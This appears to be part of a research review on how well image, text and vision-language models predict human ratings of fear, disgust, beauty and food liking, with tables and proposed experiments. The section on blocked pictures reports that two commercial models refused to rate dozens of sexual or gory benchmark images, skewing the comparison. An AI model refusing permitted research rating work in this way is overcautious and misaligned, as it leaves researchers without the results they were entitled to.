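*SpiderNets* (Pegler, Steyrl and colleagues, 2025) tested how accurately a network trained only on images could predict fear from 313 pictures related to spiders, rated from 0 to 100 by adults who are afraid of spiders. Nearly all the pictures show spiders, but a few show only cobwebs. If visible triggers were enough to predict fear, the network should be very accurate on these pictures.

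Pegler and colleagues fine-tuned four image-only networks on people's ratings. Three had been trained on category labels, and the fourth, DINOv2, was self-supervised. The results therefore reflect both what the networks learned from the ratings and what they had learned before. The networks were tested on new pictures, using average ratings from people whose answers were not used in training.

The best single model, based on DINOv2, explained 61% of the variance in the ratings, and averaging the predictions of repeated runs raised this to 66%. Noise in the ratings limits any model to about 97%. The single model was off by 9.8 points on average. Always guessing the mean would give an error of roughly 15 points, judging from the spread of the ratings.

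A network can learn a good deal about degrees of fear without captions, but about a third of the explainable variance remains unaccounted for even when a spider is visible. More data of the same kind might not make DINOv2 much more accurate, since its accuracy had almost levelled off with the pictures available.

The errors were largest for the most and least frightening pictures, which were also the rarest. The networks also made errors on unusual scenes, such as a golden spider worn as jewellery. Pegler and colleagues found that the parts of each picture that raised the predicted fear were mostly the spiders themselves. The networks evidently picked out the spiders but were less accurate at estimating how frightening they were. The researchers suggest that models combining images with text might handle ambiguous scenes better, but they did not test one.

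The 61% figure isn't directly comparable with the correlations for fear in the benchmark of generative models. Recognising the subject helps a great deal in predicting fear on a varied set such as NAPS, but very little when nearly every picture shows a spider, so a generative model might also do less well on the spider pictures.

### Published ratings and blocked pictures

Generative models could do well on these tests partly because they have memorised the ratings. Researchers published the disgust ratings for IAPS in 2005 and those for NAPS in 2016, long before any of the models existed. Romeo and Testolin consider it extremely unlikely that the NAPS pictures were in the training data, because they are available only on request. That is a good reason to doubt large-scale memorisation, but stray copies could still have been included, and the restriction doesn't cover the published tables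 of ratings. To use such a table, a model would have to match a picture to the right entry.

The pattern of scores also counts against memory as the main explanation. If the models relied on memory, they should do best on IAPS, the oldest of the three sets, and worst on LAI-GAI, which was described in a 2026 article. For disgust, they do the reverse. However, LAI-GAI's pictures were generated with AI to evoke particular emotions, so they probably match common ideas of what a disgusting scene looks like, and a model can score well on them by knowing the stereotype.

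The ratings in DIRTI and C-DIS are more likely to have been in a model's training data. Anyone can download DIRTI, and the article on C-DIS prints the mean rating for every picture next to a short description, such as "rotting meat". A model that had learned this table could reproduce a picture's rating just by recognising its subject. Testing models on photographs taken and rated after their training ended would avoid the problem.

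Safety filters also distort the comparison. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 88 of the 1,676 pictures because of sexual content or gore. Disgust was the strongest emotion for 39 of those 88, based on the number of disgust pictures with and without the refused ones. The model therefore refused about 21% of the disgust pictures but only 5% of the whole collection. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused 34 pictures, all from IAPS and all with sexual content or nudity. The newer models from both companies refused none.

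Leaving out the strongest pictures tends to lower the correlation, because the rest differ less from one another. When Nowicki and colleagues rescored five other models without the pictures that Gemini 2.5 Flash had refused, their correlations for disgust on IAPS fell by 0.02 to 0.05. Gemini's correlation of 0.82 is therefore probably a little low compared with those of models that rated every picture. The effect is too small to change the general result for disgust, but a developer can't screen gruesome pictures with a model that refuses to rate them.

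### What a disgust rating leaves out

A person who gags at a picture and a person who calmly judges it revolting can both give it a disgust rating of 6. Brain imaging gives some idea of the differences between their responses that the rating doesn't measure.

In *A neurofunctional signature of subjective disgust generalizes to oral distaste* (2024), Gan, Zhou and colleagues scanned 78 people and used machine learning to find a pattern of brain activity that predicts how disgusted a person says they are. The volunteers rated their disgust from 1 to 5 after each picture, according to *Rotten to the core*, the researchers' summary for general readers. The pattern also predicted disgust in a second group of 30 people.

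The pattern also responded to unpleasant tastes in one group of 30 people and to unfair offers in a bargaining game in another group of 43, even though neither involved disgusting pictures. It was partly distinct from the patterns for fear and general negative feeling, and each pattern best predicted its own emotion. No single brain region or network predicted disgust as well as the whole pattern.

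This pattern fits the old idea that disgust began as a reaction to bad-tasting food and later spread to moral offences. It doesn't prove that idea, because it might partly reflect a wish to reject something, which both bad food and unfair offers can prompt. But it does suggest that a disgusting photograph sets off a response people also have to things they can't see. A model could predict the disgust rating of a picture of mould without representing anything about taste.

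Researchers could also use the brain pattern to look for differences that average ratings miss, by checking whether some pictures consistently produce a stronger response than others with the same average disgust rating. If some do, researchers could test whether CLIP's embeddings predict the difference better than the embeddings of a language model given only descriptions of the pictures.

### Matched pairs as a stricter test

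A high correlation for disgust can come from a very simple skill. Suppose a model could tell whether each C-DIS picture was contaminated but knew nothing about degrees of disgust. It would give all 20 contaminated scenes one score and all 20 clean ones another. These two scores alone would correlate with the published average ratings at about 0.93, which happens to equal the generative models' average for disgust on LAI-GAI. (The 0.93 for C-DIS is a calculation from the ratings in the article.)

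The pairs make better tests possible. One could fit a linear probe to CLIP's embeddings of the DIRTI pictures and then apply it, unchanged, to C-DIS. With b for the probe's weights and u for the embeddings, the predicted difference between the two pictures in a pair is

b · u(contaminated) − b · u(clean) = b · [u(contaminated) − u(clean)]

The subtraction removes whatever the two embeddings share. If both images show a toilet from the same angle, a probe that had learned only that people dislike pictures of toilets would predict almost no difference between them.

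The first step would be to have a model choose the more disgusting picture in each pair, where guessing would score 50%. This may be easy for a good model, and there are so few pairs that even a perfect score would be compatible with a true success rate of about 83%. Predicting the size of the difference in ratings would be harder. This difference ranges from 1.7 points for a swarm of insects to 5.0 for rotting flesh with worms. Culpepper and colleagues also collected ratings for seven older pairs by Curtis and colleagues, and the ratings within some of these pairs are much closer. For example, the two intestinal-worm pictures average 3.55 and 3.16.

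The same pairs could show what images add to text. A language model would receive plain descriptions of both pictures, without words such as "filthy" or "revolting", and a probe fitted to descriptions of the DIRTI pictures would predict the difference in disgust. For some pairs, naming the contamination should be enough, because most people can tell from a description that they would prefer a bowl of food without worms. Text would be less adequate where disgust depends on how a wound or a toenail looks.

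Comparing pictures of food with and without worms doesn't separate disgust from unpleasantness, because the worms increase both. Separating them requires pictures that people find equally unpleasant but not equally disgusting, such as a festering wound and a funeral. NAPS and IAPS have ratings of both valence and disgust, so researchers could look for such pictures there and check whether a model ranks the wound as more disgusting.

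## Individual tastes and food preferences

A surgeon and an accountant may react differently to a photograph of a festering wound, but a dataset of average ratings gives the photograph only one score. A model can predict that score correctly and still be wrong about both people. The invented example below has two raters and four photographs.

| Photograph | Anna | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
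| Beach | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Car park | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Abstract painting | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| Concrete tower | 1 | 7 | 4 |

Suppose a model fitted to the averages predicts all four exactly. Its predictions have a correlation of 1 with the averages but only 0.32 with Anna's ratings and 0.32 with Ben's, so they explain 10% of the variance in each person's ratings. It predicts a 4 for both the painting and the tower, which is three points off for both people. The model's features may separate paintings from towers, but the regression doesn't learn to use that difference because the two images have the same average rating. A probe fitted to Anna's ratings alone could use it.

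### Probes fitted to one rater

Conwell and colleagues fitted such personal probes for OASIS. They used the most predictive layers of the 72 image-only object-recognition networks to fit a separate regression to each person's ratings.

| Ratings | Correlation with the average rating | Mean correlation with one person's ratings | Correlation between taste typicality and predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
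| Beauty | 0.746 | 0.430 | 0.679 |
| Valence | 0.663 | 0.404 | 0.489 |
| Arousal | 0.688 | 0.381 | 0.359 |

The correlations vary widely between people, which the means don't show. For beauty, they range from −0.08 for the least predictable person to 0.674 for the most predictable.

Part of the drop from the first column to the second occurs because a personal probe learns from about 224 photographs instead of 900, and each rating is one noisy answer instead of an average of many. The networks' features may therefore contain more information about a person's taste than these correlations suggest.

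A simple alternative is to use the predicted average for everyone. For beauty, a typical person's ratings correlate with the average rating at 0.643 (the corrected figure from the earlier table). If people's departures from the average are unrelated to the network's predictions, the predicted average should correlate with a typical person's ratings at about 0.746 × 0.643, or 0.48, compared with 0.43 for the personal probe. For valence, the same estimate gives 0.50 against the probe's 0.404. The personal probe does better only for arousal, at 0.381 against 0.33, perhaps because people differ more in what they find arousing. For beauty and valence, a couple of hundred of a person's own ratings therefore seem less useful than the ratings of the crowd.

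People with typical taste are easier to predict, especially for beauty. The number of photographs they rated can't explain this, because everyone rated between 223 and 225. Conwell and colleagues also calculated each person's typicality using only the photographs that person rated. They conclude that unusual tastes are harder to learn from the networks' features. That is plausible if common tastes depend on subjects and scenes, which the networks represent well, while unusual tastes depend more on private memories or associations.

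But careless answers would produce the same pattern. If someone clicks at random, their ratings won't match other people's, and no model can predict them. A correlation of −0.08 is about what random clicking would produce. Having people rate some photographs twice would separate the two explanations, since someone with unusual but stable taste would give similar ratings both times.

### Food ratings from CLIP embeddings

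Food is a good subject for testing predictions of individual preferences because people disagree about it so much. Kojima, Toyama and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting individual food valuation via vision-language embedding model*, had 199 Japanese adults rate 896 photographs of food from 1 to 8. They answered a different question on each of three days: how much they liked the food, how tasty it was and how healthy it was. They had nothing but water for three hours before each session, so that a recent meal wouldn't affect their answers.

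The researchers used ridge regressions to predict ratings from CLIP ViT-B/16 image embeddings, first the average ratings and then each person's. They tested each regression on the 20% of photographs left out of the fit. For comparison, they fitted the same regressions to text embeddings of the foods' names, such as "apple" or "cake". The table also includes the researchers' zero-shot predictions.

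| Method and target | Liking | Taste | Healthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP probe, average rating | 0.771 | 0.792 | 0.944 |
| Food-name probe, average rating | 0.694 | 0.710 | 0.926 |
| CLIP probe, one person's ratings | 0.674 | 0.660 | 0.835 |
| Food-name probe, one person's ratings | 0.642 | 0.620 | 0.813 |
| CLIP zero-shot, average rating | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.33 |

The personal probes do much better than those on OASIS. One likely reason is that each was trained on about 717 ratings, roughly three times as many. The two studies also used different networks and asked about different things, so the comparison doesn't show that food preferences are easier to predict than beauty.

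Kojima and colleagues don't report how well the average rating would predict one person, but their published errors allow an estimate. For liking, the average ratings vary across foods only about 0.44 times as much as one person's ratings do. The ratio is 0.47 for taste and 0.85 for healthiness. If raters are interchangeable, this ratio is also the correlation between a typical person and the average. (The article labels the errors "mean squared", but they fit its correlations only if they are the square roots of such errors, and the estimate treats them that way.)

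By this estimate, even a perfect prediction of the average rating would correlate with one person's liking at only about 0.44. The personal CLIP probe reaches 0.674, so it must have learned something about personal taste. For healthiness it reaches 0.835, no better than the average rating would do, presumably because most people agree on which foods are healthy.

Most of this personal taste can be predicted without a picture, though. Predicting liking from food names alone gives 0.642, so a person's preferences are largely about kinds of food rather than particular photographs. Using CLIP instead of names raises the share of variance explained by about 4 percentage points for one person's liking and by about 11 for average liking.

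Kojima and colleagues take CLIP's lead as evidence that preferences depend on how appearance and meaning interact. However, a food's name is a very short description. All the cookies in the set have the same label, while CLIP's embedding separates pale cookies from dark brown ones, a difference that the words "dark brown" could also capture. The set also has few pictures of each food, so differences in appearance among pictures of the same food can have little effect on the results. Comparing CLIP with full descriptions, using many pictures of the same dish, would test more fairly what the photograph adds.

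Raw pixel values gave correlations between 0.16 and 0.30, lower than CLIP's, and three networks trained on ImageNet labels also did worse than CLIP. As in the other comparisons of this kind, CLIP differed from these networks in its training images as well as its use of captions, so captions alone may not explain its advantage.

The personal weights can also be used to profile the eater. Among picky eaters, the weights for liking and taste tended to point away from healthy foods. The weights of people with more symptoms of poor mental health did not point in a common direction, but the model fitted their liking ratings less well (p = 0.024). Kojima and colleagues suggest that these people's preferences are less consistent. The difference appeared for only one of the three questions, so it should be replicated before anyone relies on it heavily.

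### Asking CLIP whether food is tasty

For the zero-shot predictions, Kojima and colleagues measured how similar each photograph's CLIP embedding is to the embedding of the sentence "This is a tasty food" and to those of two similar sentences, one calling the food a favorite and the other calling it healthy. These similarities explain about 3% of the variance in average ratings for liking, 5% for taste and 11% for healthiness. Probes fitted to the same image embeddings explain 59%, 63% and 89%, so the embeddings contain far more information about the ratings than the similarities capture.

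Both methods predict healthiness best. Kojima and colleagues think CLIP captures objective properties of food better than subjective preferences. They also note that CLIP was trained mostly on English captions while the raters were Japanese, which could matter more for taste than for health.

The method is probably part of the problem. Each score uses a single sentence, without subtracting the score for an opposite such as "This is a bland food", so a photograph may score high just because it clearly shows food. "This is my favorite food" is even harder to use, since people could write it under almost any dish. A zero-shot score is also the same for everyone, so it can't predict how people's tastes differ.

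### What a person's own ratings add to the crowd's

A service that recommends pictures can't ask every new user for 700 ratings. In *What Do Vision-Language Models Encode for Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment?*, Ryu and Yanaka (2026) tested personal probes with 10 or 100 ratings from each of 200 people who had rated photographs in PARA. The probes used features from inside generative vision-language models, rather than CLIP embeddings or ratings the models write out. Ryu and Yanaka scored the predictions for each person separately, because a correlation pooled over everyone can rise if the model has only learned that some people give high marks to everything.

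With 100 ratings, the best probe reached a mean rank correlation of 0.611. Ten ratings were too few to learn a person's taste from scratch: the probes reached only about 0.4, below the 0.570 from asking a generative model for a rating.

Jadhav, Beriwala and Kim (2026), in *Undertone*, start from other people's tastes instead. They fit a set of weights to each of the other raters, and then calculate the average weights μ and a table Σ of how the weights vary between people. Given a new person's ratings y of pictures with features X, the estimate of that person's weights is

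ŵ = (Σ⁻¹ + XᵀX/σ²)⁻¹ (Σ⁻¹μ + Xᵀy/σ²)

where σ² is the noise in a single rating. With no ratings, this is just μ, the taste of the crowd. As ratings come in, the estimate moves towards the person's own taste, mostly in directions in which other people are known to differ.

In an invented example with only one weight, for colourfulness, each picture is either colourful (+1) or dull (−1). The crowd's average weight is 0.2, the variance between people is 0.09, and σ² is 1. If a new person's ratings alone give a weight of 0.8, the estimate is 0.48 after 10 ratings and 0.74 after 100.

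Jadhav and colleagues combined features from six generative models with embeddings from CLIP, SigLIP (another contrastive model) and DINOv2. The table gives mean rank correlations with individuals' ratings. The "atypical raters" are the 50 people in PARA who agree least with the crowd.

| Ratings used | Photographs (PARA) | Photographs, atypical raters | Artworks (LAPIS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other people's only | 0.640 | 0.457 | 0.421 |
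| Other people's and 10 of the person's own | 0.648 | 0.473 | 0.532 |
| Other people's and 100 of the person's own | 0.676 | 0.524 | 0.627 |
| 10 of the person's own only | 0.325 | 0.246 | 0.265 |
| 100 of the person's own only | 0.606 | 0.464 | 0.554 |

For ordinary photographs, most of the accuracy comes from predicting the average rating, and 100 of a person's own ratings add only about 0.04. For artworks, they add about 0.21. This fits the finding by Vessel and colleagues that people agree much less about art than about landscapes. *Visual features explain dynamic aesthetic experiences across distinct movie content* reports a similar pattern for film. Models trained on some viewers' beauty ratings also predicted other viewers' ratings, but less well for *Loving Vincent*, the more artistic of the two films, than for *Home*.

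The small gain for photographs seems to reflect the person's own taste. When Jadhav and colleagues replaced a person's 100 ratings with another rater's ratings of the same pictures, the correlation fell by 0.051. The method still works least well for people whose taste is unlike anyone else's, because it has no examples of how they might differ from the crowd.

The results provide little evidence about CLIP in particular, because Jadhav and colleagues don't report a score for CLIP alone. In a variant of the method with 100 personal ratings, the three image encoders together reached 0.645 and the generative models 0.666, but one of the three encoders, DINOv2, was trained without captions. *XPASS-Vis* (2026) builds more directly on CLIP, using a frozen ViT-B/16 to predict how ratings are distributed over all users and then tuning a second model with 100 ratings from each person. *Personalized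 Image Aesthetic Assessment via Preference-rich Sample Mining and Cohort Merging* (2026) also uses other people's ratings, but looks for groups of users whose taste resembles the new user's.

### Describing the rater in words

A description of the rater would be easier to collect than ratings. Nowicki and colleagues tested such descriptions in a pilot for *Visual Affect Analysis*, using Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the AI-generated pictures from LAI-GAI. They told the models a rater's age, gender and country, or how strongly the rater felt the emotion in question before seeing the picture, or all of these. They measured the change in prediction error as an effect size, Cohen's d, where positive values mean lower error.

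The effects were small and inconsistent. The full description helped most with arousal (0.34 for Gemma and 0.12 for Gemini), but for excitement, fear and neutral feeling it sometimes helped one model and hurt the other. Age, gender and country alone tended to make predictions worse (−0.21 for disgust and −0.27 for sadness with Gemma). The models may have relied on stereotypes about demographic groups, though the pilot didn't test this.

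The prompt also asked for the response of "an average person with a similar demographic profile", so the models were still predicting a group's typical response. People of the same age, gender and country can disagree completely about a painting. Nowicki and colleagues call the pilot exploratory and say it can't support strong conclusions.

An interview could reveal more about a person's tastes than demographic facts do. *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment via LLM-Based Interviews* (2026) has a language model interview people about their preferences, then trains a personal model on the interviews and their ratings of pictures. The study used 300 pictures and 30 participants, all in their twenties and 25 of them men, so the claim in its title needs testing on a wider range of people.

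Culture may matter more when researchers represent it with specific knowledge rather than a country's name. *ArtECulture* (2026) tests generative models on how people from different cultures respond emotionally to art. It compares training a model on examples with letting it search a database of cultural associations, and finds a trade-off between accurate predictions and good explanations.

The food study can't separate culture from the other reasons for CLIP's weak zero-shot results, because all its raters were Japanese. Separating them would require people in two countries to rate the same photographs. Researchers could then fit a probe on CLIP embeddings to one country's average ratings and test it on both countries' averages. If the ratings were equally reliable in both countries and the probe did much worse on the other country's averages, the drop in accuracy would measure how differently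 people in the two countries weigh the same visual features.

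## What the cases have in common and where they differ

All the experiments so far compare a model's output with what people said about pictures or words. They differ in what the model learned from, whether its weights were also trained on human ratings, and whether it predicted the responses of a group or of one person. The scores in the table can't be ranked across rows because they use different measures and pictures. The last two rows cover ratings written by generative models, while the others cover predictions made from a network's features.

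| Study | Model | Training data | Target | Fitted or zero-shot | Average or individual | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conwell and colleagues, 2025 | Image-only (ConvNeXt) | 14 million labelled pictures | OASIS and Vessel ratings | Fitted | Average | 0.729 of explainable variance |
| Same | Contrastive (CLIP) | 400 million captioned pictures | Same | Fitted | Average | 0.870 |
| Same | Nine matched models | 15 million pictures, with or without captions | Same | Fitted | Average | Captions instead of self-supervision: −0.009 to +0.046 |
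| Same | 72 image-only networks | 1.2 million labelled pictures | OASIS beauty | Fitted | Individual | Mean correlation 0.430 |
| Conwell and colleagues, 2024 | Text-only (SBERT) | Text | OASIS beauty, from captions | Fitted | Average | 0.599, against 0.827 for CLIP with the pictures |
| Hentschel and colleagues | CLIP | Captioned pictures | AVA contest votes | Two phrases; fitted | Average | Correlation 0.453; 0.694 |
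| Bustos and colleagues | CLIP | Captioned pictures | Positive or negative (WEBEmo) | Zero-shot; fitted | One label per picture | 72.5% correct; 80.0% |
| Yonekura and colleagues | CLIP | Captioned pictures | Valence and arousal of places | Fitted | Average | 86.5% and 80.7% of variance |
| Kojima and colleagues | CLIP | Captioned pictures | Liking of food | Zero-shot; fitted | Both | Average: 0.17; 0.771. Individual, fitted: 0.674 |
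| Pegler and colleagues | Image-only (DINOv2) | Pictures without captions | Fear of spider pictures | Fitted | Average | 61% of variance |
| Xu, Peng and colleagues | Generative, text-only (GPT-3.5) | Text | Valence of words | Zero-shot | Average | Rank correlation 0.90 |
| *Visual Affect Analysis* | Seven generative vision-language models | Text and pictures | Disgust | Zero-shot | Average | Mean correlation 0.81 to 0.93 |

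Fitting improves accuracy in every row that has both kinds of prediction, and for food it accounts for nearly all of the accuracy. Only the nine matched models share the same training pictures.

### Three questions in one

Asking whether training on images and text together captures what text alone misses combines three questions:

- Does a description preserve what people react to?
- Does a text-trained model know how people evaluate the thing described?
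- Do captions improve an image encoder?

The first two questions correspond to the two ways the caption experiment could fail, through the caption or through the text encoder. Captions may improve CLIP's image encoder regardless of the answers to those questions.

Model results give only a lower bound on how much a description preserves. A probe on the best captions explains 72% as much variance in OASIS beauty ratings as one on CLIP's image encoder. For predicting one person's liking of food, the food's name does about 90% as well as CLIP. A few words therefore preserve more of what matters for one person's taste in food than of what matters for a photograph's average beauty rating.

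GPT-3.5's ratings of words are the best evidence of what a model learns about evaluation from text, because nobody fitted them to human answers. The caption experiment hardly tests this, because its probe was trained on human ratings.

The nine matched models show whether captions improve an image encoder. This is the best-controlled experiment, but it measures how much language adds to vision, and the original question was how much vision adds to language. The two amounts can be very different. On OASIS beauty, the best image-only network in the 2024 preprint explains 0.746, the best text-only combination explains 0.599, and CLIP ViT-B/32, which was trained on both images and text, explains 0.827. If these models were matched, language would add 0.08 to vision, while vision would add 0.23 to language. The nine models can't be used to measure the second amount because none of them is text-only.

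Even a matched version of the 0.23 would combine the effects of two differences. CLIP was trained on pictures, and it also received the photograph during the test, while the text-only model received a caption. Isolating the effect of training would require giving both models the same caption. CLIP's text encoder could be used for this, but Conwell and colleagues did not include it among their caption encoders.

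### What the ratings supply to a probe

Because human ratings set its weights, a successful probe may only be combining a network's "spider" or "sunset" with the raters' "bad" or "good".

Conwell and colleagues' description of their networks fits this account. They define perception as forming representations that refer mainly to external objects, and say that the networks have no affect. They think the networks succeed by learning where to place a new picture in relation to earlier ones. If so, the evaluation must come from the human ratings.

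A thought experiment makes the point exact. Suppose that everyone's preferences were reversed, so that a photograph rated 6 on the seven-point scale got a 2. With the ratings centred on zero, this replaces y with −y. The weights of a ridge regression then become

(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀ(−y) = −b

If the ratings all changed sign, the predictions fitted to them would too, and the correlation between predictions and ratings would stay the same. CLIP's unchanged embeddings would still score 0.870 if people loved rotting food and hated sunsets. The score shows that the embedding separates pictures that people respond to differently, but not which ones it marks as good.

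Yonekura and colleagues used a measure of whether neighbouring pictures have similar ratings. It is also unaffected, because it contains only products of two ratings, and reversing both ratings leaves their product unchanged.

Zero-shot scores, by contrast, don't depend on the ratings, so reversing everyone's preferences would change the correlation on AVA from 0.453 to −0.453. A positive correlation is therefore evidence that CLIP itself associates higher-rated photographs with praise. Hentschel and colleagues did use votes to pick the words "outstanding" and "horrible", but a dictionary of synonyms had already determined which was praise and which was criticism.

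How well CLIP can evaluate images without being fitted to people's ratings depends on what is being rated. Matching images to phrases of praise achieves much of a fitted probe's performance in predicting AVA's votes, but very little of it in predicting how much people like food. In both cases the text encoder supplies the meaning of the praise, so a good zero-shot score shows that a model can learn evaluation from captions, but not that it could do so from vision alone.

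*Less is more* uses an image-only network, which has no text encoder to test in this way. It tests the hypothesis that people enjoy pictures that take the visual system little energy to process. The researchers counted how many units became active when VGG19, an object-recognition network, processed each picture, and used the count as a proxy for energy use. They repeated the count with 1,000 untrained copies of the network. They report that liking falls as estimated energy use rises. They did not fit the measure to ratings, and the hypothesis predicted the direction of the relationship, so the opposite result would have refuted it. However, the number of active units in VGG19 is a crude proxy for energy use in a brain, and it might simply reflect how cluttered a picture is.

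Accurate prediction within a category, such as faces or spiders, shows that the embeddings encode more than an image's subject. But the probe still has to learn from the ratings which differences raise or lower a score, and it would learn reversed preferences for faces just as well.

A probe fitted to landscapes can predict preferences for faces only if what separates good landscapes from bad ones also separates good faces from bad ones. If people reversed their preferences for faces but not for landscapes, the same probe would get the faces backwards. Image-only networks mostly fail such transfer tests and CLIP does better, which is the best evidence from fitted probes that CLIP has something like a general dimension of value. The evidence is indirect because different categories share visual content as well as value. A ruined building and a neglected animal may both be dirty, for example,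 so a probe could rate both low by detecting dirt.

Probes also reveal little about which visual features matter. *Visual features explain dynamic aesthetic experiences across distinct movie content* describes this problem for regressions on deep networks in general, calling the models "essentially black boxes". The simpler features it uses are easier to interpret but leave a considerable share of the variance unexplained.

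### Vision, captions or better descriptions

Self-supervised networks learn without labels or captions, and their accuracy is the main reason to think that visual statistics are largely enough to predict how people evaluate images. Conwell and colleagues mention a theory of "micro-valences", which holds that people perceive a slight positive or negative value even in everyday objects. If the networks' features are a proxy for that value, a probe fitted to them extracts information they already contained.

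Brain recordings give this view some support. *Dynamic neural representations of scene beauty are relatively unaffected by stimulus timing* tested whether scenes with similar beauty ratings also produce similar brain responses, moment by moment. It compared an earlier experiment with two new ones, one that changed how long people saw each scene and one that had them judge the time of day instead of beauty. Neither change made a significant difference to the beauty-related signals. If the signals appear when nobody is asking about beauty, deliberate judgement probably doesn't produce them. But the experiments may have missed a real difference, and the time-of-day ratings were correlated with beauty (−0.32).

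CLIP's results make a good case for joint training. CLIP leaves half as much unexplained as the best image-only network, its lead grows on unfamiliar kinds of picture, and it can often tell good photographs from poor ones without any fitting. Romeo and Testolin draw a similar conclusion from generative models, suggesting that the ability to judge emotional content can emerge from training on many pictures paired with descriptions, although their study had no model trained without such pairs. The opinions in captions don't weaken this case, because they are one of the things joint training can use. The small effect of captions in the matched models does weaken it, though those models learned from far fewer pictures than CLIP.

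The argument for text depends on the weakness of the captions and text encoders in existing tests. Conwell and colleagues compare a good description to the work of an expert orator, who can convey more feeling than a novice even without emotional adjectives.

Du and colleagues derived numbers from the choices Llama-3.1 and Qwen2-VL made about emotional videos, then mapped which parts of the image drove each number. The two models' numbers correspond to much the same visible objects, and in many cases their maps were nearly identical. This suggests that descriptions of the videos convey which objects evoke which emotions. The maps don't show that Llama-3.1 could find the objects, because it never received the videos, and a vision network presumably had to connect its numbers to the images.

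The claim that text suffices is trivially true if any text counts, because a list of every pixel's colour preserves the photograph completely. The claim is more interesting when limited to descriptions that one person could write and another could understand, so an experiment should show how accuracy rises with the length of such descriptions. Text suffices in a useful sense if accuracy with 100 words is nearly as high as with the picture, but the claim is of little practical interest if most of the difference remains at 2,000 words.

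Conwell and colleagues propose using the gap between picture and description to measure the degree to which beauty is ineffable, meaning impossible to put into words. For the same photographs and ratings, the gap is 0.23 with their best captions and encoder but 0.44 with CLIPCap and GPT-2. Only the programs differ, so until better ones stop narrowing the gap, it reflects their quality as well as the limits of language.

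### Predicting a reaction and having one

According to some psychological theories, a picture contains only part of what produces an emotion. In Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory of constructed emotion, the brain produces an emotion by using concepts learned from experience to interpret signals from the body and the senses. Appraisal theorists such as Phoebe Ellsworth and Klaus Scherer trace emotions to how people assess a situation, including whether it is unexpected, whether it helps or threatens their goals, who caused it and whether they can cope. Under both theories, the same photograph can evoke different emotions in different circumstances.

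*Seeing Through Feeling* (Vukosav, Zuber and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which people with depression more often took neutral faces to be sad. They also rated faces as attractive less often than other people did, but there was no such difference for landscapes. A frozen network produces the same embedding for a face regardless of who is looking at it.

Context affects ratings too. In *An fMRI study of crossmodal emotional congruency*, people rated a figurative painting as more beautiful when its emotion matched that of something they perceived through another sense. Matching made little difference for scrambled versions that kept only colour and other simple features. The statistics imply only 19 participants, but appraisal theories would predict this pattern, since context mattered mainly when people could recognise something in the image.

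Words can also change what a picture means to a viewer. *Artistic-Value Descriptions Are Associated with Higher Aesthetic Ratings than Social-Value Descriptions* reports this association for AI-generated variants of classical paintings. It argues that people may judge an image differently depending on whether they see it as an example of technique, a cultural symbol or a comment on society.

This is consistent with the probes' accuracy, because standard picture ratings come from people who get little context, and averaging removes most of the effect of their moods. But the theories limit how far the results extend, since a probe that predicts average responses to isolated photographs could do much worse if the same photographs appeared with different stories.

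*Visual Affect Analysis* uses these theories to explain why models have more trouble with surprise and arousal than with disgust or fear. Newer models that reason before they answer might gain most on ambiguous pictures. Gemini 3 Flash named the strongest emotion better than Gemini 2.5 Flash on NAPS (a weighted F1 of 84 against 76) but worse on LAI-GAI, where the pictures are more stereotyped (61 against 70). Nowicki and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps with context but leads to second-guessing when the answer is obvious. They did not test this, and the two open Qwen models that reason did worse on NAPS than the best older Qwen model.

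A rating may also be a poor record of the viewer's reaction. Nowicki and colleagues describe an IAPS picture of two nude men that got high ratings for surprise, probably in part because the questionnaire had no option for sexual arousal. A model that predicts "surprise" for this picture matches the ratings but may not have predicted what viewers felt.

*How do Faces Influence Behavior?* (Zhang and Winkielman, 2026) separates feelings from inferences about what a stimulus means. Someone who sees a smile can infer that it is safe to approach, and the smile can also improve their mood. Either could lead to a more favourable judgement, and some effects of facial expressions may involve no conscious feeling. A model could reproduce the judgement by learning what smiles mean, without having anything that corresponds to the change in mood.

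Accurate prediction also does not imply that a model represents pictures as the brain does. *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* (2026) tested both for street scenes. Seven sets of image features predicted people's ratings with a correlation of at least 0.80. But when the researchers compared which scenes had similar features with which scenes produced similar brain responses, the seven sets reached only 21% to 51% of the best match that noise in the brain data allows. The participants' own ratings matched their brain responses even less well, so the mismatch is not unique to the models. The recordings cover an early window, from 150 to 500 milliseconds, and evaluation may shape later responses more.

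Nobody appears to have published a formal reply to the 2025 survey. The closest criticism is of deep networks as models of human vision in general. Bowers and coauthors argue that predicting behavioural and brain data well is unlikely to advance the understanding of vision, and that researchers should develop models to explain rather than to predict. They don't object to using networks to test hypotheses. By their standard, the study that showed people pictures upside down is more informative than another increase in a probe's correlation, because it changed what people could recognise and measured the effect on their feelings.

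Valuing something goes beyond predicting or feeling. A film distributor can accurately predict which films audiences will love and still dislike all of those films. Similarly, a probe's score for a sunset estimates what people will say about it, but nothing in CLIP makes it seek out sunsets.

### An experiment that could decide

A decisive experiment would use one collection of captioned pictures to train a text-only model on the captions, an image-only model on the pictures, and a joint model on both. A further control would train on the same pictures and captions without the information about which belong together. All four models would need to be similar in size and use equal amounts of computation. Researchers would repeat the experiment with several collection sizes, from 15 million to 400 million pairs, to show whether captions matter more at scale.

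Each model that learns from captions would have a second version trained on the same captions without evaluative words such as "beautiful" and "disgusting". Since deleting words also makes captions shorter, a third version should be trained on captions with the same number of neutral words removed instead.

The test would require photographs taken after the models' training data were complete, with unpublished ratings of valence, arousal, beauty and disgust. As in the experiment with human readers proposed earlier, people would rate the photographs from neutral descriptions alone, but here with descriptions of 10, 100 and 500 words. The researchers would test every model against the same ratings, and each comparison would address a different question.

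| Comparison | Input at the test | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Joint model and image-only model | Pictures | What captions add to an image encoder |
| Joint model and text-only model | The same descriptions | What training on pictures adds to a language model |
| Joint model with each kind of input | Pictures, then descriptions | What the descriptions fail to convey to this model |
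| Human readers and text-only model | The same descriptions | What the text-only model fails to infer |
| Joint models with original and cleaned captions | Pictures | What opinions in the captions contribute |

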